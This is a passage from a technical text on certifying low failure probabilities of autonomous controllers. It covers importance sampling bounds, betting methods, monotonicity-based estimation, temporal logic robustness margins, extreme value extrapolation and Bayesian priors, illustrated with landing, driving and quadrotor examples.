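The mixture also limits how many runs a poor choice of h can waste. For a given relative error, the tester needs at most about 1/(1 − α) times as many runs as with plain sampling. If h alone would have worked well, the mixture needs at most about 1/α times as many runs as h alone. With α = 0.5 and failures only at X ≥ 6, a relative error of 10% takes about 1,500 runs, compared with 690 for h alone. When the second failure region at X ≤ −5.7 is included, it takes 25 billion runs, compared with 14 billion for plain sampling.

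The mixture does not find the second region any sooner, though. With 1,500 runs, the estimate is still about 10⁻⁹ almost every time, because the 750 or so nominal runs together have less than a one in 100,000 chance of reaching X ≤ −5.7. The average weight is now close to 1, so checking it no longer reveals the problem. As Choi and Glynn note, adding nominal runs improves accuracy only at sample sizes where plain sampling would be at least as good as sampling from h. The mixture is useful for certification because the largest possible weight is known, so an upper bound can allow for failures with large weights that have not yet appeared.

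### An upper bound for weighted runs

The Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to importance sampling, because the results are no longer zeros and ones. Each run contributes Z, which is its weight if it fails and 0 if it passes. Dietrich and colleagues start from a version of Bernstein's inequality that estimates the variance from the data. Maurer and Pontil published it in 2009 for independent results X between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − β,

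E[X] ≤ X̄ + √( 2V ln(2/β) ÷ N ) + 7 ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1))

where X̄ is the average of the N results and V is their sample variance.

Since Z lies between 0 and W, the inequality applies to Z/W. Multiplying everything by W turns it into a bound on p:

p ≤ Z̄ + √( 2V ln(2/β) ÷ N ) + 7W ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1))

Here V is the sample variance of Z. Dividing Z by W divides its variance by W², so W cancels out of the middle term. It remains in the last term, which allows for heavily weighted failures that the sample may have missed. This formula comes from the paper's proof. In the printed theorem, the last term is instead under the square root.

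If no run fails, the first two terms are zero, and the last is about 10/N at 95% confidence with α = 0.15. Certifying a target of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes at least ten million runs, compared with three million for plain counting. Relying more on h raises this minimum to 17 million runs for α = 0.5 and 86 million for α = 0.9.

Part of this minimum is unavoidable because, as in black-box testing generally, all the runs may miss a rare failure. Suppose the system fails with probability ε under nominal conditions, but only in cases that h never samples. Then only runs drawn from the nominal distribution can find the failures, and the chance that all N runs miss them is (1 − (1 − α)ε)^N. Keeping this chance below 5% takes about 3.0/((1 − α)ε) runs, or 3.5/ε for α = 0.15. The difference between 3.5 and 10 comes from slack in the inequality.

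### Results for common failures

Dietrich and colleagues first search for failures to find the distribution h. They fit a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results and mostly test starting conditions close to the predicted edge of the failure region. They then enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, a region with flat sides, and sample starting conditions uniformly from it.

In the first experiment, a car must brake to avoid hitting the one ahead. Every starting condition in the test set would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated car brakes at only 3 m/s². It failed when it started in a thin strip along the edge of the set, giving a failure probability of about 0.0085. The gap between this value and the importance sampling bound shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of simulated trajectories, compared with 1/√N for the bound from plain counting.

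The second system was a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, which had to climb above 0.92 meters and stay below 1.5 meters. Both methods used a million runs and β = 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain counting. A separate simulation of 100 million runs estimated the actual failure probability at about 0.0137. Plain counting would have needed more than ten million runs to get as close as importance sampling did. Importance sampling gave the tighter bound even though the polytope left out some of the failures.

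These failure probabilities are about 8,000 and 14,000 times a target of 10⁻⁶, and neither system used a neural controller. A million plain runs of the quadrotor contain more than 13,000 failures, so most of the gap between the bound and the true value comes from random variation in the failure count, which importance sampling reduces. At 10⁻⁶, the last term of the formula matters far more. With the quadrotor test's settings, a million runs could not give a bound below 4 × 10⁻⁵, however well h matched the failures. Importance sampling would also no longer converge faster than plain counting, which already gives a bound proportional to 1/N when no failures occur.

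### Betting on the failure probability

Betting methods remove most of the slack in the upper bound. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) test each candidate mean m of a bounded quantity by placing imaginary bets against it.

The bets extend the imaginary stake used earlier for failure counts. To show that p is below m, the tester multiplies the stake after each run by

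1 + λ(m − Z)

where λ sets the size of the bet and is small enough that the stake can't become negative. As before, the stake starts at 1, and the tester can certify at 95% confidence that p is below m once it reaches 20. The tester may adjust λ during the campaign, as long as each bet depends only on earlier runs.

The largest allowed bet sets λ close to 1/W. If no run fails, the stake reaches 20 after about 3.0W/m runs, or 3.5/m for α = 0.15, which matches the unavoidable minimum. However, a single failure with the maximum weight would eliminate nearly all of the stake. Betting 90% of the largest amount leaves a tenth of the stake after such a failure and raises the minimum to 3.9/m.

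In *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found in simulations that their betting intervals were much narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality or the empirical Bernstein inequality. They note that both inequalities' intervals are special cases of the betting method, with particular rules for choosing the bets.

The table compares the number of runs needed to certify a target ε at 95% confidence with α = 0.15. It assumes that h matches the failures perfectly, which is the best case for importance sampling, and uses the largest allowed bet. The plain counting plans give the controller about a 90% chance of passing.

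| True failure probability | Plain counting | Weighted Bernstein bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 4.7/ε | 11/ε | 3.9/ε |
| ε/2 | 25.5/ε | 20/ε | 7.0/ε |
| 0.9ε | about 800/ε | 101/ε | 35/ε |

Importance sampling helps most when the controller only just meets the target. Plain counting then needs many runs to distinguish a failure probability of 0.9ε from ε, while weighted runs can measure the probability precisely. Importance sampling barely helps when the controller is ten times better than required. In every row, the number of runs still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

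### Ruling out failures with a monotonicity assumption

The nominal runs are needed only because failures might lie where samples from h never fall. Arief and colleagues avoid the nominal runs by assuming that the failure region is monotone, meaning that if a run fails, any run in which every random input is at least as extreme also fails. Their method, Deep-PrAE, uses this assumption to enclose all possible failures before estimating their probability.

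Suppose a landing passes with an 8 m/s gust and a 3 m/s tailwind. Under the assumption, it would also pass with any weaker gust combined with any weaker tailwind, so one passing run rules out failure in a whole box of conditions. The tester simulates many runs, rules out a box for each one that passes, and treats all conditions outside the boxes as possible failures. This outer region contains every real failure, along with some conditions in which the controller would pass.

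The next step is to find the region's dominating points. For Gaussian inputs, the first is the most likely point in the region. Draw a plane through this point at right angles to the line from the average conditions. If part of the region lies on the near side of the plane, the most likely point there becomes the second dominating point and gets its own plane. The search continues until every point in the region is on or beyond at least one plane. The proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one centered at each dominating point. Leaving out a dominating point can cause the underestimation described in the theorem.

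The outline of the boxes has many corners, which can produce thousands of dominating points. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate passing from failing conditions, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes, and checks this with an optimization program. The region not classified as safe has a smoother outline and still contains every failure. The final estimate requires no further simulation of the controller, because the network classifies each sampled condition as safe or as a possible failure.

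The assumption lowers the minimum number of runs because it limits the weights much more tightly than a defensive mixture does. In the Gaussian example, suppose the tester knows that failures can occur only at X ≥ 6. With the proposal centered at 6, no failure can have a weight above e⁻¹⁸, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With W set to this value, the weighted Bernstein bound typically gives an upper bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence after 1,000 runs, compared with a true p of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain counting would need more than two billion runs to reach the same bound, even if none of them failed.

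Arief and colleagues prove a less specific guarantee. With high probability, the estimate is not much below p, and the number of runs needed grows only as a power of ln(1/p). They do not give the number of runs for a particular target and confidence level, so a tester would still need a formula like the weighted Bernstein bound to issue a certificate.

### Tests of Deep-PrAE

Arief and colleagues first tested the methods on a mathematical example with two inputs and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated relative error was below 5% in most cases. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two Gaussians worked well, but a tester would have to know in advance that two were enough. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds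 throughout, even though it learned the failure region from the single-Gaussian method's runs.

Using the boxes directly also gave valid bounds, but they were up to a hundred times higher than Deep-PrAE's. At one setting, this method found 64 dominating points, compared with two for Deep-PrAE.

In another example, the system fails outside a five-dimensional ball. Every point on the surface of the ball is equally likely, so there are infinitely many dominating points. Cross-entropy estimates were too low even with 75 Gaussians, and their calculated errors were again small. Deep-PrAE's bounds were valid. In a third example, a ten-step random walk, Deep-PrAE's bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

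The most realistic test simulated one car following another for 60 seconds. The driver in front changed the throttle at random every four seconds, giving 15 random inputs. The car behind used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets its acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Deep-PrAE found 42 dominating points, while using the boxes directly gave 5,644. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸ took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, with a relative error of about 1%. They estimate that plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

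These times probably refer to different accuracies. At a probability of 10⁻⁸, plain sampling needs about a trillion runs for a relative error of 1%, and finishing them in 3.7 months would require more than 100,000 runs per second. The speedup at equal accuracy may therefore be much larger. A bigger uncertainty is whether the bounds were correct. Plain sampling produced no crashes, so there was no independent value to compare them with. The evidence for monotonicity was a set of plots that varied two of the first five inputs and held the others fixed.

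### Whether neural controllers fail monotonically

For some hazards, monotonicity is a reasonable assumption. If a crosswind is so strong that the rudder cannot hold the aircraft on the runway, the rudder will also fail to hold it in a stronger one. These failures come from physical limits, so the choice of controller makes little difference.

A neural network's own decisions can also cause failures, and those decisions don't necessarily get steadily worse as conditions worsen. For example, a landing network might abandon the approach in strong wind, which the requirement permits, but try to land in moderate wind and crash. The near miss that Bak and Tran traced to a jump between −180 and 180 degrees is probably another exception to monotonicity. If such failures occupy a thin strip with harmless encounters on both sides, no reordering of the inputs makes them monotone.

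Even with a simple controller, the failure region may not be monotone when disturbances come in sequence. A gust to the left can cancel an earlier gust to the right, so making one of them stronger may prevent a failure. In the driving test, if the front car brakes harder early on, the car behind might slow down sooner and avoid a later crash. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such regions. They suggest that a learned transformation of the inputs might make some of them monotone, but leave this to future work.

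A large number of inputs is an obstacle even where the assumption holds. Suppose every input in a passing run is more extreme than 90% of the values that occur in operation. With 15 independent inputs, that run rules out failure in 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of all conditions. With one gust at each of the 1,200 steps in a landing, it rules out failure in only about 10⁻⁵⁵ of them, so the outer region would include nearly all conditions and the upper bound would be close to 1. Arief and colleagues' analysis of how much the method overestimates p includes an error that shrinks with the number of simulated runs n only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving this error takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

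Testers can look for violations of monotonicity in the runs they already have. The failure region is not monotone if one run fails while another that is more extreme in every input passes. Among 10,000 runs with 15 independent inputs, only about 3,000 of the 50 million pairs can be compared this way, so finding no violation is weak evidence. A tester who is still unsure can use Deep-PrAE's proposal as h in a defensive mixture and count every failure in the simulator, including those outside the learned region. The bound is then valid whether or not the failures are monotone, but with α = 0.15 it again needs at least 3.5/ε runs.

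## What signal temporal logic margins add to pass-or-fail results

A simulator records the whole flight path, but a tester who only counts failures keeps only whether each run passed. A landing along the center line and a landing along the runway's edge both count as passes, although the second came much closer to failing. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, gives engineers a standard way to compute each run's margin, which measures how close it came to failing. Once the runs exist, computing the margins takes almost no extra computation.

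### A landing requirement and its margin

Suppose the aircraft must stay within 20 meters of the center line for the whole 120 seconds, and must slow to 15 meters per second or less at some moment in that time. In signal temporal logic this is

□[0,120] (20 − |y| ≥ 0) ∧ ◇[0,120] (15 − v ≥ 0)

Here y is the sideways distance from the center line in meters and v is the speed in meters per second. The symbol □ stands for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ∧ for "and".

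Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a signed number, the robustness margin ρ. They build it up from the parts of the formula:

| Part of the requirement | Its margin |
|---|---|
| A condition f ≥ 0 at one moment | The value of f at that moment |
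| "Not" A | Minus the margin of A |
| A "and" B | The smaller of the two margins |
| "Always" A | The smallest margin of A over the interval |
| "Eventually" A | The largest margin of A over the interval |

A positive margin means that the trajectory satisfied the requirement, and a negative one means that it violated it. Five moments from one landing are enough to show the calculation:

| Time (s) | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
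|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from center line (m) | 12 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 minus distance | 8 | 13 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Speed (m/s) | 70 | 68 | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| 15 minus speed | −55 | −53 | −47 | −13 | 5 |

The "always" part has margin 8, the smallest value in its row. The "eventually" part has margin 5, the largest in its row. The landing as a whole has margin 5.

Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas that shows how far a trajectory can change without changing its pass-or-fail result. If the margin is 5, any other trajectory whose distance and speed stay within 5 units of this one at every moment gets the same result. Fainekos and Pappas use the same idea to account for the time between recorded steps. At ten records a second, no moment is more than 0.05 seconds from a record. An aircraft that drifts sideways at no more than 2 meters per second can move at most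 0.1 meters from its nearest recorded position in that time, so if the distance margin is above 0.1 meters, the result also holds between records.

These margins measure closeness in space but not in time. An aircraft that first slows to 10 meters per second after 119 seconds has the same speed margin as one that does so after 90 seconds, although a two-second delay would make only the first fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second margin to measure how far events can shift in time before the pass-or-fail result changes.

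### The same count without further assumptions

Margins alone do not reduce the number of runs needed to certify a failure probability, because a controller that fails only under one undiscovered set of conditions can have large margins under all others. A million landings with large margins therefore support the same bound on that probability as a million landings recorded only as passes.

Margins let the tester make a stronger statement from the same runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses the smallest of N sampled margins as a limit. Like the largest observed deviation in scenario theory, this limit takes as many runs as the zero-failure bound, but it applies to the size of the margin instead of whether a run passes. If the smallest margin in three million landings is 1.2, the tester can certify at 95% confidence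 that at most one landing in a million has a margin below 1.2.

Margins help with the gap between the simulator and the real aircraft, which more simulation cannot narrow. Suppose engineers can show that, in the same conditions, the real aircraft always stays within 1 meter and 1 meter per second of the simulated one. By the theorem above, every landing that passes in simulation with a margin over 1 also passes on the real aircraft, so the certificate for 10⁻⁶ applies there too.

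Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, develop this argument for a small racing car that drives through a hallway using lidar and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They trained several neural controllers for each by trial and error. The detailed simulator of the underwater vehicle was too slow to produce much data, so they trained on a simpler model and bounded how much worse the margins could be in the detailed simulator. The bound depends on how closely trajectories from the simpler model and the detailed simulator agree. They can calculate this closeness for some classes of system, but in their experiments they had to estimate it from trajectories of both.

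*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) summarizes the margins with risk measures instead of a failure count. The value-at-risk at the 1% level is the margin that only 1% of runs fall below, and the conditional value-at-risk is the average margin within that worst 1%. The paper applies both to four neural lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. Comparing these values is a good way to choose between controllers that have not failed yet. After 299 runs, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs would have a margin no lower than the smallest one seen. Making the same claim for all but one run in a million still takes about three million runs.

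Conformal prediction has the same limitation when applied to margins. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) uses it to predict, partway through a run, whether the whole run will satisfy its requirement. The method corrects the predicted margin by an error observed in earlier runs. A guarantee that fails at most once in a million requires at least 999,999 earlier runs, and even then it holds only on average over test campaigns.

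A more recent approach measures the room for error in the operating conditions instead of in the outcome. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between training a neural controller and checking it statistically, enlarging the region of conditions where it passes. They found that the size of the final region indicates, before deployment, how good the controller is. The approach does not reduce the number of runs needed to certify a given failure probability inside the region.

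### If the margin changes smoothly

Margins reduce the number of runs needed once the tester knows a limit on how fast they can change. This limit is a Lipschitz constant L, which means that changing the random inputs by a distance r never changes the margin by more than L × r. A run with a positive margin m then rules out failure at all inputs within a distance m/L of its own. If these regions together cover all possible inputs, the failure probability p is zero, and no confidence level is needed.

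Ruling out failure everywhere is difficult with many inputs because the number of runs needed grows exponentially. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and each run rules out failure within 0.05 of its own value in every input, then one run covers a cube with sides of 0.1, and covering the full range of d inputs takes 10^d runs.

| Random inputs | Runs if each clears 0.05 | Runs if each clears 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
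| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 6 | 1 million | 16,000 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 2 million |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,200 | 10¹²⁰⁰ | about 10⁸³⁹ |

With six inputs, the middle column requires fewer runs than the three million needed for a target of 10⁻⁶, and those runs support a much stronger conclusion. Covering the input space is infeasible with 1,200 gusts, regardless of the margins.

The table assumes that the tester places the runs on a grid. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, analyze random placement. They simulate M random inputs, draw the smallest convex shape around the outcomes, and pad it by a chosen width a. Suppose D balls of radius a/(2L) cover the inputs, and a random input falls in any given ball with probability at least Λ. The chance that the padded shape misses a possible outcome is then at most

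D × (1 − Λ)^M

If a million balls are needed and each has a probability of one in a million, 95% confidence takes 17 million runs, 17 times as many as the grid. Under the theorem as printed, the balls need to cover only the boundary of the input set, which is enough when the most extreme inputs produce the most extreme outcomes. If a controller performs worst in a moderate wind, the balls must cover the interior too.

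A valid L is also hard to find for a closed loop. If one control step can enlarge a small difference by 1%, 1,200 steps can enlarge it by a factor of about 150,000. The true L may be far smaller, because a good controller shrinks differences, but the tester would have to prove that. A controller that changes its command abruptly may have no finite L.

### Estimating the smoothness from samples

One shortcut is to estimate L from the runs. The best-known attempt is CLEVER, introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It scores image classifiers, not controllers, but the reasoning is the same. The margin is the network's output for its chosen label minus its output for another label. Dividing the margin by L gives a distance within which no change to the image can switch the prediction to the other label.

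L is the steepest slope of that margin anywhere near the image. To estimate it, Weng, Zhang and colleagues computed the slope at random points in 500 batches of 1,024 and kept the steepest from each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima and used that upper end as their estimate of L. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, justifies using this distribution.

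They compared the scores with the smallest image changes found with known attacks. A score was too high if an attack succeeded with a smaller change. For two of three large networks, at most 4% of images had scores that were too high. For the third, Inception-v3, up to 25% did, though usually only slightly too high. A standard goodness-of-fit test had accepted the fitted curve for nearly all images, so a good fit did not guarantee a valid limit.

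Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input to one of 255 levels before it enters the network. The slope is then zero at almost every point, so CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score, even if a jump between levels easily changes the label. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes L finite but does not improve the estimate. If the ramps take up a hundred-millionth of the range of a single input, the chance that any of the 512,000 sample points lands on one is about 0.5%.

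Later in 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by replacing such a rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes. This works if the tester knows about the step. Goodfellow had accepted that, but he was more concerned that the tester gets no warning when a less visible cause, such as limited numerical precision, has flattened the slopes. Rounding also occurs in control systems. Bak and Tran rounded the inputs of their collision avoidance networks to make a proof possible, and slopes sampled from the resulting controller would be zero.

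### If the spread of the margins is known

Instead of limiting how the margin varies from one input to the next, the tester can limit its distribution over all runs. Let μ be the mean margin, σ its standard deviation, and k = μ/σ the number of standard deviations between the average run and failure. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation:

p ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + k²)

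For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁶, k has to be 1,000, which means the average margin must be 1,000 standard deviations above zero. A landing controller with an average distance margin of 15 meters would need a standard deviation of no more than 1.5 centimeters.

The requirement is so severe because it must allow for a distribution that puts nearly all runs at a comfortable margin and a fraction 1/(1 + k²) at failure. A failure that has probability 10⁻⁶ and falls 16 meters below the average margin accounts for only 1.6 centimeters of the standard deviation.

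A sub-Gaussian distribution is one whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. Assuming this about the margins changes the bound to

p ≤ e^(−k²/2)

| Assumption about the margins | k for 10⁻⁶ | k for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Known mean and standard deviation only | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Also sub-Gaussian | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Exactly Gaussian | 4.8 | 6.0 |

If the average margin is 15 meters and the standard deviation is 2.5, then k is 6. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 2.7%, and the sub-Gaussian bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the assumption about the tail. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation of ordinary margins quite well, but they contain no evidence about margins six standard deviations below the mean.

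Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, applies the weaker assumption to the inputs. She uses an optimization program to check that the network stays safe under the worst input distribution with a known mean and covariance. The method also covers closed loops and needs no sampling. But for any quantity that depends linearly on the inputs, the worst case at a level of 10⁻⁶ again lies 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, so the method is more practical for risk levels of a few percent than for certifying rare failures.

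### If the shape of the tail is known

Extreme value theory offers an assumption between these two. The tester chooses a threshold and looks only at the runs with margins below it. For each of these runs, let y be the distance by which the margin falls short of the threshold. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the theory to train agents, states the underlying theorem. As the threshold becomes more extreme, the distribution of y approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, for which

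Pr( shortfall greater than y ) = (1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ)

The scale b is a typical size of the shortfall, in the same units as the margin. The shape ξ determines how quickly larger shortfalls become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/b). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail than this, while a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at y = b/|ξ|, the largest shortfall the formula allows.

This theorem holds for a wide range of distributions, so the assumption is less restrictive than it may look. The tester estimates ξ and b from the runs past the threshold, extends the curve to a margin of zero, and multiplies the resulting probability by the fraction of runs past the threshold. This gives an estimate of p even when no run failed.

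Suppose 1% of landings pass the threshold, the scale is half a meter, and failure lies 8.05 meters past the threshold, or 16.1 times the scale.

| Shape ξ | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The standard error of the fitted shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of runs past the threshold. A campaign of 10,000 landings has about 100 such runs, so the standard error is about 0.1. Raising the shape by one standard error gives a failure probability p of 7 × 10⁻⁷, and lowering it by one gives zero. At 95% confidence, the shape could be as high as 0.16, which would put p at about 4 × 10⁻⁶. That is thousands of times higher than the central estimate, but still about 80 times lower than the bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ from counting 10,000 passes.

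A longer campaign gives a much more precise estimate. With about 27,000 runs past the threshold, the usual large-sample formula for the errors in both shape and scale gives a standard error of a factor of two. Collecting those runs takes 2.7 million landings, compared with three billion for certifying 10⁻⁹ by counting. Margins therefore reduce the number of landings about a thousandfold, provided the tail follows the curve all the way to failure.

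The theorem does not guarantee that the fitted curve stays accurate for any particular distance beyond the data, because it only describes what happens as the threshold goes to its limit. It also describes a single distribution in which the same causes produce near misses and failures. The glare failure from the splitting example, which has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, does not affect the margins until it causes a crash. There is a 97% chance that it never occurs in 10,000 landings, and the fitted tail could then give an estimate of 10⁻⁹.

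### Near misses and crashes on the road

Road safety researchers have tested this kind of extrapolation against real crashes, which is rarely possible in aviation. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) fitted a tail distribution to near misses from 250,000 kilometers of driving without a collision. The predicted rate of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics, which were available because the cars had human drivers.

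The result depends on how the tester measures closeness to a collision. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, compared measures that reach their limit at the collision itself with measures that reach it when a collision becomes unavoidable, and found that the second kind worked better. A likely reason is that the danger of a given time to collision depends on speed. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking about 1.9 seconds away at 30 m/s, but only about 0.3 seconds away at 5 m/s. A recorded time of one second is therefore a certain crash at the higher speed and an ordinary maneuver at the lower one, and mixing the two distorts the tail of the distribution. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, confirm that the choice of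 measure strongly affects the conclusion.

More recent work has automated the choice of threshold and extended the data. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) used field data from Volvo cars and the Brake Threat Number, which compares the braking a car needs with the braking it has available. They reported the mean time between failures with confidence intervals. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies by Anis and colleagues that estimated crash risk from near misses recorded by automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

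Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, came closest to testing a neural controller this way. They simulated five hours of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, with a neural network driving every car, and fitted tail distributions to the time to collision. They fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the five predictions, then repeated the analysis with one fit to all the data. The table gives crashes per year at four of the junctions.

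| Junction | Police records | Average of five fits | One pooled fit | Simulated crashes, counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The averaged predictions fell within the 95% interval of the recorded rate at all five junctions, and the pooled predictions did at three. This was an easy test, since three recorded crashes in three years are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 2.9 a year. The difference between the two middle columns is more informative. At junction b, two ways of fitting the same simulated traffic give results that differ by a factor of about 180.

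Negative shape parameters explain the very low predictions. At junction c, the pooled fit had a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33. Its tail ends 1.27 seconds past the threshold, 0.23 seconds short of a collision, so the fitted probability of a crash is zero, even though the junction had two crashes in three years. Underestimates like this are dangerous in certification because they can lead to approving an unsafe system.

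The last column supports using margins. One simulated crash in five hours scales up to 1,752 a year, and the network produced 27 crashes at junction d. Its training data included many near misses but hardly any crashes, so only its near misses were realistic. If a simulator is reliable for near misses but not for failures, extrapolating from margins can estimate the failure rate more accurately than counting simulated failures.

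### Margins that jump

All three assumptions are weakest for controllers that switch between modes. Suppose a landing network normally steers smoothly, with margins between 5 and 12, but switches to a different strategy in one landing in 100,000, and one in five of those landings leaves the runway. The failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. A campaign of 10,000 landings has a 90% chance of never showing the second mode, and the tail of the first mode contains no information about it. The near miss that Bak and Tran traced to a jump between −180 and 180 degrees is a small-scale example.

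Liu and colleagues also ran their five junctions with a conventional rule-based driving model. Its smallest times to collision formed several separate clusters. Fitted shape parameters ranged from −0.8 to −3.8, and estimates below −1 are unreliable. Every prediction was either invalid or zero. A second rule-based model gave similar results. Liu and colleagues suspect that the default settings were at fault, because earlier studies obtained useful predictions after adjusting the model to local traffic. The poor fits made the problem visible here, but they would not reveal a mode that never appears in the data.

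A tester who can see which mode the controller is in can fit a tail for each mode separately and add up the results, weighting each by how often its mode occurs. But a mode that arises once in 100,000 landings appears only about ten times in a million, which is far too few to fit a tail. The tester can start extra simulations in that mode, provided they know how often it arises and which states lead into it.

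### Margins that depend on units

The landing at the start had a margin of 5, the smaller of 8 meters and 5 meters per second. If speed is measured in kilometers per hour instead, the speed margin becomes 18 and the margin of the whole landing becomes 8. The flight is the same and still passes, but its margin now measures distance instead of speed.

Changing a unit does not affect the failure count, but it does affect estimates of the standard deviation, the tail shape and L, because it changes which runs count as the closest to failure. If most low margins come from sideways drift, a fit to the combined margin mainly describes drift, even when excess speed is more likely to cause an accident. Splitting methods have the same problem when they use margins as scores.

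Dividing each part by its own limit removes the units, giving 8/20 = 0.40 for distance and 5/15 = 0.33 for speed in the example. This scaling is still arbitrary, because using a third of one allowance need not be as dangerous as using a third of another. It is safer to fit a separate tail to each part and add the resulting failure probabilities. The sum is at least as high as the probability that one or more parts fail, and calculating it doesn't require comparing meters with meters per second. This approach does require dividing the allowed error β among the parts, as is done for several planned checks.

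## Using prior evidence to reduce the number of failure-free runs

The counts so far were calculated without any evidence about the controller from before the first run. But engineers may have proved that part of the system is correct, or an airline may have flown an earlier version for years. Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such evidence. The assessor first describes their beliefs about the failure probability p as a probability distribution, called the prior, then updates it with the test results to get the posterior.

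### Starting from ignorance

If the prior has density π(p), the probability that p is at most ε after N failure-free runs is

Pr( p ≤ ε | N passes ) = ∫₀^ε (1 − p)^N π(p) dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N π(p) dp

Each pass multiplies the weight given to a value of p by 1 − p, which shifts belief toward smaller values.

A uniform prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − ε)^(N+1), which is the zero-failure bound with one extra run. For the reactor software, Littlewood and Wright calculate 4,602 demands instead of 4,603. The 99% now means the probability that this particular system meets its target, given the prior.

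Although the uniform prior is meant to express ignorance, it gives p only a one-in-a-million chance of being below 10⁻⁶ before any testing. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It requires only 1.9/ε failure-free runs at the 95% level, compared with 3.0/ε for the uniform prior. Failure-free runs alone cannot show which prior is right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long software will keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. They describe prior belief about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, and the chance of surviving another t hours is

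( (b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t) )^a

Under one prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a system that has run for time t₀ without failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. It therefore has an even chance of surviving another period as long as the first. A uniform prior on p gives a similar result for landings. After three million clean landings, the assessor is 95% sure that p is below 10⁻⁶, but only about 50% sure that the next three million will all be clean.

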